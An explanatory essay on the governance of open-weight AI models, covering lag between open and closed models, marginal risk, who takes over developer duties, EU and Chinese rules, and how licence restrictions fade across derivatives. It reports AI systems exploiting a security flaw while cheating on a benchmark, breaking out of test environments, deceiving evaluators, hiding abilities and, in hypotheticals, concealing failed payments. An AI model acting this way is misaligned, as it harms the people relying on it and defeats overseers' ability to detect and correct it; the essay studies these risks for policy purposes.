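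The author would switch to opposing open release if open models could speed up AI research substantially, by perhaps half, or could copy and sustain themselves. Open release would also have smaller benefits if companies gave outside researchers better access to closed models. Thezvi notes that a developer can let researchers examine a model's internals without putting the weights online. Such access has to stay on the developer's own systems. Meta gave selected researchers download links to its first Llama model in 2023, and the weights soon leaked.

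It is unclear how much alignment research needs the largest open models. One commenter on the essay found little sign that safety researchers had used the full DeepSeek models, and said they mostly worked with versions small enough to run cheaply. The author replied that people did use 70-billion-parameter models and would probably move to larger ones. Che and colleagues' study of tampering and O'Brien and colleagues' study of data filtering fit the commenter's view, as both used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. But Dombrowski and colleagues needed Llama 3 405B to show how the safety gap grows with size. Small open models seem to provide much of the benefit, but researchers need a large one to study some questions.

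### The danger inside the leading companies

Anthropic expected a substantial share of the sabotage risk from Claude to come from its own internal use, where a misaligned model could corrupt its successors. If the same is true of other leading companies, much of the risk remains even when weights are kept closed.

The break-in at Hugging Face is the most vivid example of how keeping a model closed can fail to contain it. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown security flaw while trying to cheat on a benchmark. No one had published the models' weights.

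After the incident, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that the company had permanently deactivated the model, according to notes that thezvi reproduces. OpenAI could do that because it held the weights. The incident is good evidence that serious misbehaviour can start inside a leading company, but it also illustrates Amodei's warning that nobody can revoke a model once its weights are public.

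Access to a leading laboratory matters largely because of its computing power. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says that early critics of openness expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak, allowing anyone with a copy to become a frontier laboratory. Training turned out to need enormous resources, so although people can use an open model today, few can improve on it. A misaligned copy faces the same limit, which makes it much less likely than a model inside a leading laboratory to influence the next generation of models.

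That limit does not apply to every kind of harm. An agent needs far less computing power to break into a hospital's network than to train a new model, and governments and banks can give an open model access to important systems. Open release also does not remove the internal danger, so the risk from outside uses adds to it.

### How much warning does the lag give?

Several of these arguments depend on how far open models trail closed ones. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute put the gap in hacking ability at 4 to 7 months, and Bengio and colleagues gave a range of 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability. *Open Questions On Open Weights* uses a figure of about 6 months and describes the gap as stable for several years. However, the gap may be shrinking. *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* quotes an earlier Epoch AI analysis that found a lag of about a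 year, with a range of 5 to 22 months, while Epoch AI's average since January 2026 is 4 months. The two Epoch AI figures may not measure quite the same thing.

The August essay's author concludes that the takeover threat from open models is limited. If closed models are aligned and open ones turn out to be dangerous, the closed ones will have about six months to warn people and help them prepare. But part of that time goes on finding the problem:

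usable warning = lag − time to notice the problem − time to prepare

Anthropic took about three months to find the earliest of the break-ins it disclosed in July. If open models lag by six months, that would leave three months to prepare before open models of similar ability were available. Anthropic took about seven months to find the break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and by then such open models would already have been available.

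A warning about one model may also be a poor guide to another. If a closed model learns to break out of test environments, open models will probably be able to do so some months later. It is less certain that they will be inclined to, since even Anthropic's models differed greatly in their willingness to take harmful actions. General rankings do not help much with this. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models on one such index, but a high rank does not show whether a model would hide a plan from its user.

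A lag measured in months can also mislead when progress speeds up. Four months of fast progress may create a larger gap in ability between two models than a year of slow progress did. Defenders with closed models could then have a larger advantage but less time to use it.

### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds beyond what would have happened without it. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) designed a framework for estimating marginal risk from misuse. An assessor identifies the threat, the existing risk and the existing defences, looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily defences could adapt, and states the remaining uncertainties. The researchers applied the framework to earlier studies and found too little research to characterise the marginal risk of open models for several kinds of misuse,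 including cyberattacks and biological weapons.

The idea works well for misuse, where attackers can switch between equally good tools. Misaligned models don't substitute for one another in this way, because each deployed model brings its own chance of going wrong.

Marginal risk can still be useful for misalignment with a different baseline, which is what the same users would have run instead:

added incidents = incidents on the open model − incidents on whatever it replaced

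Suppose people run 100,000 agents on a new open model. Without the release, 80,000 of those agents would have run on a closed model that causes one serious incident a year for every 10,000 agents. The other 20,000 would not have existed.

| Yearly incidents per 10,000 agents on the open model | Incidents with the release | Incidents without it | Added by the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 8 | 12 |
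| 1 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 8 | −3 |

In the middle row, the open and closed models are equally safe, but the release still adds incidents because more agents are running. A safer open model could reduce the total. Comparing hacking or biology scores, the usual way to estimate marginal risk, would not reveal either effect.

The average also doesn't show how incidents cluster. If all 100,000 agents share a flaw that one unusual event sets off, there may be no incidents for years and then thousands in a day. The July letter criticises closed models as single points of failure. Tse and colleagues have the same worry about a large share of applications being built on a few open models. The risk of clustering depends on how many different models people rely on, and openness could increase or reduce that number.

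### Evidence that would help to settle the dispute

Each side could gain or lose support from observations that researchers and companies could realistically make.

| Point in dispute | Would suggest that open release adds danger | Would suggest that it adds little, or helps |
|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | Firms that log everything find more unprompted harm from open models than from closed ones doing the same work | Equally thorough logs show no difference |
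| Further training | Ordinary fine-tuning often produces broad misalignment | It rarely does, even across many models and tasks |
| Careless operators | Misaligned agents cause serious harm where nobody was monitoring them | Defences stop such agents even when their owners do nothing |
| Outside research | Small open models, or private access to closed ones, yield the same discoveries | Public weights of large models lead to fixes that developers adopt |
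| Access to a laboratory | Agents outside the leading companies cause harm on a comparable scale | The gravest incidents still depend on internal access, despite good records elsewhere |
| Lag | Open models gain a dangerous ability before defenders are ready | Warnings from closed models arrive in time and lead to action |

The test of further training would be the easiest to begin, because researchers could compare a random sample of public derivatives with the originals. The sample would need to include models fine-tuned for ordinary work, because studying only "uncensored" models would mostly show what happens when someone removes a model's refusals on purpose. Comparing incident rates fairly would be much harder, because firms would have to share records of their own agents' failures.

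## Who can take over the duties that the developer can no longer perform?

The developer of a closed model can perform several duties for everyone who uses it: testing the model, monitoring what it does, correcting it, recording its failures, reporting them and paying for the harm. After an open release, the developer can no longer do most of this for other people's copies. Other parties could take over much of it, but few have both the means and a reason to do so.

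### From the developer to the data centre

Tse and colleagues write that responsibility for an open model falls to "a distributed set of actors along the value chain". The table's entries on what each of these parties can do are inferences. A hosting site, unlike a commercial host, only stores the model's files. The deployer is whoever puts the model to use.

| Party | What it can see | What it can stop | What would make it act |
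|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own tests and use, and whatever users report | Its future releases and its own service | Reputation, law, sales of related services |
| Modifier | Its training data and its own tests | Publication of its own version | Complaints about its product; law, if the change is large |
| Hosting site | Public files, model descriptions, download counts | New downloads from its own site | Legal orders, public pressure |
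| Commercial host | Customers' traffic, if it keeps and checks it | Its customers' access | Contracts, liability, abuse of its machines |
| Deployer | Everything its agent does, if it logs it | Its own agent | Its own losses, claims from people harmed |
| Computing provider | Who pays, how much computing they use, some network traffic | The machines it rents out | Unpaid bills, abuse complaints, legal orders |

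The deployer is best placed to see what an agent does, and it has a strong motive to investigate when the agent harms it, for example by deleting its files. If the agent instead breaks into someone else's network, the deployer may lose nothing and never find out.

A developer may have commercial reasons to keep looking after an open model. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes a Chinese strategy of giving the weights away and selling the technology around them. A company that does this could lose customers if it neglects the model, and it can monitor and correct the copies it hosts for them.

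Modifiers know best what they have changed in a model, but they may know little about the model they started with. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) found that people who publish or reuse models trace a model's ancestry by reading documentation, using platform tools and checking several sources, but run into fragmented registries and undocumented base models. Technical tracing can fill some of the gaps, but a modifier who doesn't know a model's parent is unlikely to hear a warning about that parent.

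Computing providers may be the only party with any control over an agent that has no legal owner, but their bills look much the same whether a customer is running a translation service or a rogue agent. Anyone who owns suitable hardware does not need a provider.

A developer of open-weight models can perform testing before release more fully than its other duties, and an outside body could check that work. But the US government's review of advanced models apparently leaves out open-weight ones, according to Tech Policy Press. The exclusion seems to cover both American models and the Chinese ones that many American companies use.

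The duty to pay for harm is harder to assign. If a hospital's agent falsifies records, the fault might lie in the original weights, in a modifier's training data or in the tools that the hospital connected. Tse and colleagues say it is still unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies an open model for harmful purposes, and responsibility for an accidental fault is no easier to assign.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes that commercial distributors of open models should bear proportionate legal responsibility for foreseeable harms, following the logic of the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive. This would give commercial hosts a reason to test the models they sell access to, but it would not cover volunteers who upload derivatives for free. A host could also argue that it could not have foreseen a rare trigger that the developer and its auditors had missed.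 A public warning would make that argument much weaker, so good reporting would also help determine who is liable.

### A wider margin before release

The uneven division of these duties is one reason for the lower risk threshold that Tse and colleagues want for open models. Their method considers four dimensions:

- **deployment environment**: where people use the model, and under what rules and oversight;
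- **threat source**: who or what could set off the harm, such as a criminal, a careless operator or the model's own misalignment;
- **enabling capability**: the skills that make the harm possible;
- **societal resilience**: how well society can withstand the harm and recover.

A model crosses a risk threshold when the first three together exceed what the fourth can absorb. There is no formula for this, so deciding whether a model has crossed the threshold takes judgement. An open model reaches the threshold sooner because more people can modify it and nobody controls where it runs.

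The judgement puts the model in a zone. In the green zone, the developer may publish the weights if the risk is acceptable for modified versions too. In the yellow zone, the developer must restrict access or widen it in stages, and in the red zone, it suspends the release.

Take an imagined model that can break into poorly maintained business networks but normally refuses to.

| Dimension | Closed release | Open release |
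|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | One service, with logs and filters | Any machine, with whatever logging its owner chooses |
| Threat source | Customers whom the developer can suspend | Anyone, including teams that publish versions without refusals |
| Enabling capability | What the model does with its safeguards on | What a well-resourced team could get out of it by fine-tuning |
| Societal resilience | Many networks still lack basic fixes | The same, though defenders can also run the model themselves |
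| Plausible zone | Yellow: release with identity checks and filters | Red: hold the weights back |

The result could change without any change to the model. If most of the vulnerable networks had been fixed six months later, society could absorb more risk, and the developer might reasonably publish the same weights.

An assessor should not count the same danger twice. If the capability score already comes from a hostile fine-tuning test, the ease of fine-tuning is no longer a reason to lower the threshold for that score, but the lack of control over where the model runs still is.

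Although the method is meant for misuse and accidents, Tse and colleagues list misalignment as a possible threat source. But their more detailed analysis ranks human actors by how well they can modify a model, from ordinary users to well-resourced teams. That ranking is of little use for assessing misalignment. If the imagined model sometimes hides its failures during long tasks, an ordinary firm that trusts the unmodified model with its accounts may be in more danger than a team of expert hackers.

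Resilience to hidden failures requires a firm to check its agents' work routinely, though software fixes would still help if the model broke into networks.

A lower threshold is still useful if it applies to unexplained behaviour as well as to skill. Suppose testers find three deceptive acts in 10,000 runs and cannot say what caused them. The developer of a closed model might reasonably release it to a few customers and keep investigating, since the developer could withdraw the model if things got worse. A developer about to publish weights should find the cause first.

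### Who answers for a derivative?

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model. Tse and colleagues note that the provider of an openly licensed model with systemic risk, the law's category for the most capable models, must still evaluate it, run adversarial tests, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The demands are lighter for less capable models. Signatories to the EU's voluntary code of practice are expected to keep standardised documentation for at least ten years, but according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, free, open-source models that pose no systemic risk are exempt.

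Someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version if the changes significantly alter its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat this condition as met if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵ operations.

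Ordinary fine-tuning rarely comes close to that. Anthropic's 5% limit for patches to its own models is far stricter because it is a share of the original *fine-tuning* computation, which is usually a small part of the total. Like Brundage and colleagues' definition of a developer, the European test may cover a company that makes a model much more capable, but it will exclude nearly everyone who misaligns one by accident.

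In September 2026, China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published guidance called the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*. It calls for clear safety responsibilities for model developers, service providers and users. A firm that fine-tunes a downloaded model and sells a service built on it could have more than one of these roles.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the committee's previous version, from 2025, as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. Like Tse and colleagues, that version warned that flaws in a base model could spread. Version 3.0 criticises closed models as well as open ones, because a closed model's developer designs the safeguards alone and outsiders struggle to check them.

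TC260 also deals with misalignment more directly than Tse and colleagues do. Its list of model risks includes taking permissions or resources without authorisation, deceiving evaluators and hiding abilities. It mentions models that broke out of test environments into real systems.

Chinese officials and researchers described how this should work in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the website of China's national radio. Companies are to build safety into every stage from design to withdrawal. One researcher described a system that combines companies' own assessments with third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. An official at a data centre under the national internet regulator acknowledged that open-source components still lack routine professional testing for backdoors. Without it, a firm that downloads a derivative has to look for hidden triggers itself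 or trust whoever uploaded it.

### Do restrictions travel with the weights?

A developer can try to pass duties on through its licence, for example by banning certain uses and requiring anyone who shares a derivative to repeat the ban. Each derivative inherits the weights automatically, but the restriction remains public only if everyone who modifies the model restates it.

In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They collected records of 2,142,823 public model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2025 and identified about 1.03 million links between a model and its parent. They then selected 1,916 models that had no known parent and whose licences restricted harmful uses, and followed 133,812 descendants through up to ten generations.

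Visible restrictions disappeared quickly, with a half-life of 1.31 generations. After one generation, the public evidence was good enough to settle which restrictions applied for 38% of descendants. That share rose above 50% at times over the next three generations, then fell to 26% at the sixth and 9% at the seventh. The researchers call the seventh generation the "governance horizon", because beyond it at least 80% of descendants lack enough evidence.

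The drop after a single generation is more worrying than the horizon, because most derivatives are only a few generations from their source.

Other studies found similar losses. Google's licence for its Gemma models requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement. However, *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that when a derivative's licence differs from the original, it is most often Apache-2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains Gemma's use restrictions. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) followed models into applications and found that licences written specifically for machine learning, many of which prohibit certain uses, survived only 4.2% of the time. It advises anyone who needs compliance to use contracts or controlled access in addition to licences.

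Openness alone may not explain the problem. Xu and colleagues made a similar measurement for PyPI, a public library of Python software, starting from packages with strict licences. On a scale from 0 to 1, average licence strictness fell to 0.53 after one step and 0.42 after two, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 through the fifth. Software packages normally list the packages they depend on in a form that computers can read. The result fits the idea that better records of ancestry would help, but it is only suggestive because the two measures are not identical.

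The researchers also simulated rules that a hosting site might impose, including one that would copy a parent model's restrictions to any child with missing information. If the site applied this rule to fewer than half of these cases, the horizon stayed at seven generations. Many models come from families in which no ancestor has stated any terms, so the rule had no restrictions to copy.

Requiring every model to declare a licence worked better. The horizon averaged 8.5 generations when the site enforced this in half the cases, and 19.8 when it did so in three-quarters. Part of this gain is an artefact of the simulation, which labelled a model "restrictive" when it had no stated terms to inherit. That default fills in the record without showing what the original developer wanted.

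These results cover one site at one time, and a legal duty still applies when a web page omits it. A use restriction is also an imperfect stand-in for a safety duty. But a warning that a model misbehaves in some rare situation would probably be passed on the same way, with each person who modifies the model having to repeat it in their own description. A developer that relies on this can expect many readers to miss the warning after the first modification.

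### Where export controls still have a hold

Governments can put pressure on parts of the chain without anyone's cooperation. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, an article for the legal and national security publication Lawfare, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

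His opening example involves closed models. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers. The order had an immediate effect because Anthropic ran the service. A similar order about already public weights would have left every existing copy working.

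Others disagree about which chokepoints matter most. Just Security still values controls on advanced chip-making equipment, which impose costs and delays, but doubts that they can decide who leads in AI when people everywhere are adapting open models. The International Center for Law & Economics thinks the debate overstates the long-term importance of hardware and neglects cloud services, APIs and identity checks. *The Open-Weight Paradox* favours controlling hardware, because weights spread as easily as encryption software while chips are physical objects that inspectors can check. It proposes requiring several countries to agree before anyone activates a restriction built into chips, and keeping public logs to discourage governments from using such restrictions for censorship.

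For misalignment, all of these controls have the same limitation. They limit who can get a model or the means to run it, but a misaligned model can harm a lawful owner. Restricting chips might reduce the number of large models in use or slow the next release, but it would not help a hospital discover that its agent was falsifying records.

### Many watchers, no whole picture

Dividing the duties may leave nobody able to understand a failure. Suppose an agent built on a derivative model starts hiding failed payments. The deployer notices missing money, and the commercial host has logged some odd requests. The modifier knows that the training data rewarded cheerful progress reports. The original developer once saw a similar lie in testing. Each clue has an innocent explanation, and the four parties may never speak to one another.

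Anthropic could rerun Mythos 5's break-in because it had the transcripts, the weights and the people who had trained the model. After an open release, an investigator might have to get these from several organisations, some of which have good reasons to withhold information.

Having several observers makes the public less dependent on one company's candour. A single company with all the evidence may not examine it, or may not tell anyone what it finds. Anthropic found its models' break-ins only after outside prompting, and the UK AI Security Institute caught Mythos 5 in a test the institute ran itself.

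How far the reply succeeds depends on whether the watchers can stand in for one another. Suppose five parties each have an 80% chance of doing their part. If any one of them could expose the problem alone, the chance of exposure would be

1 − 0.2⁵ ≈ 99.97%

If all five had to contribute a piece, it would be

0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

Outside testers who examine the same public weights are close to the first case. The parties in the payment example are closer to the second, because each sees something the others do not.

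In 央广网's report, a council member of China's cybersecurity industry alliance suggested that industry bodies pass information about incidents to security firms and to organisations that use AI. By pooling reports, such a body could connect clues that looked harmless separately, if the parties had logged them and were willing to share them. It would still have to persuade the owner of each copy of the model to act on its warning.
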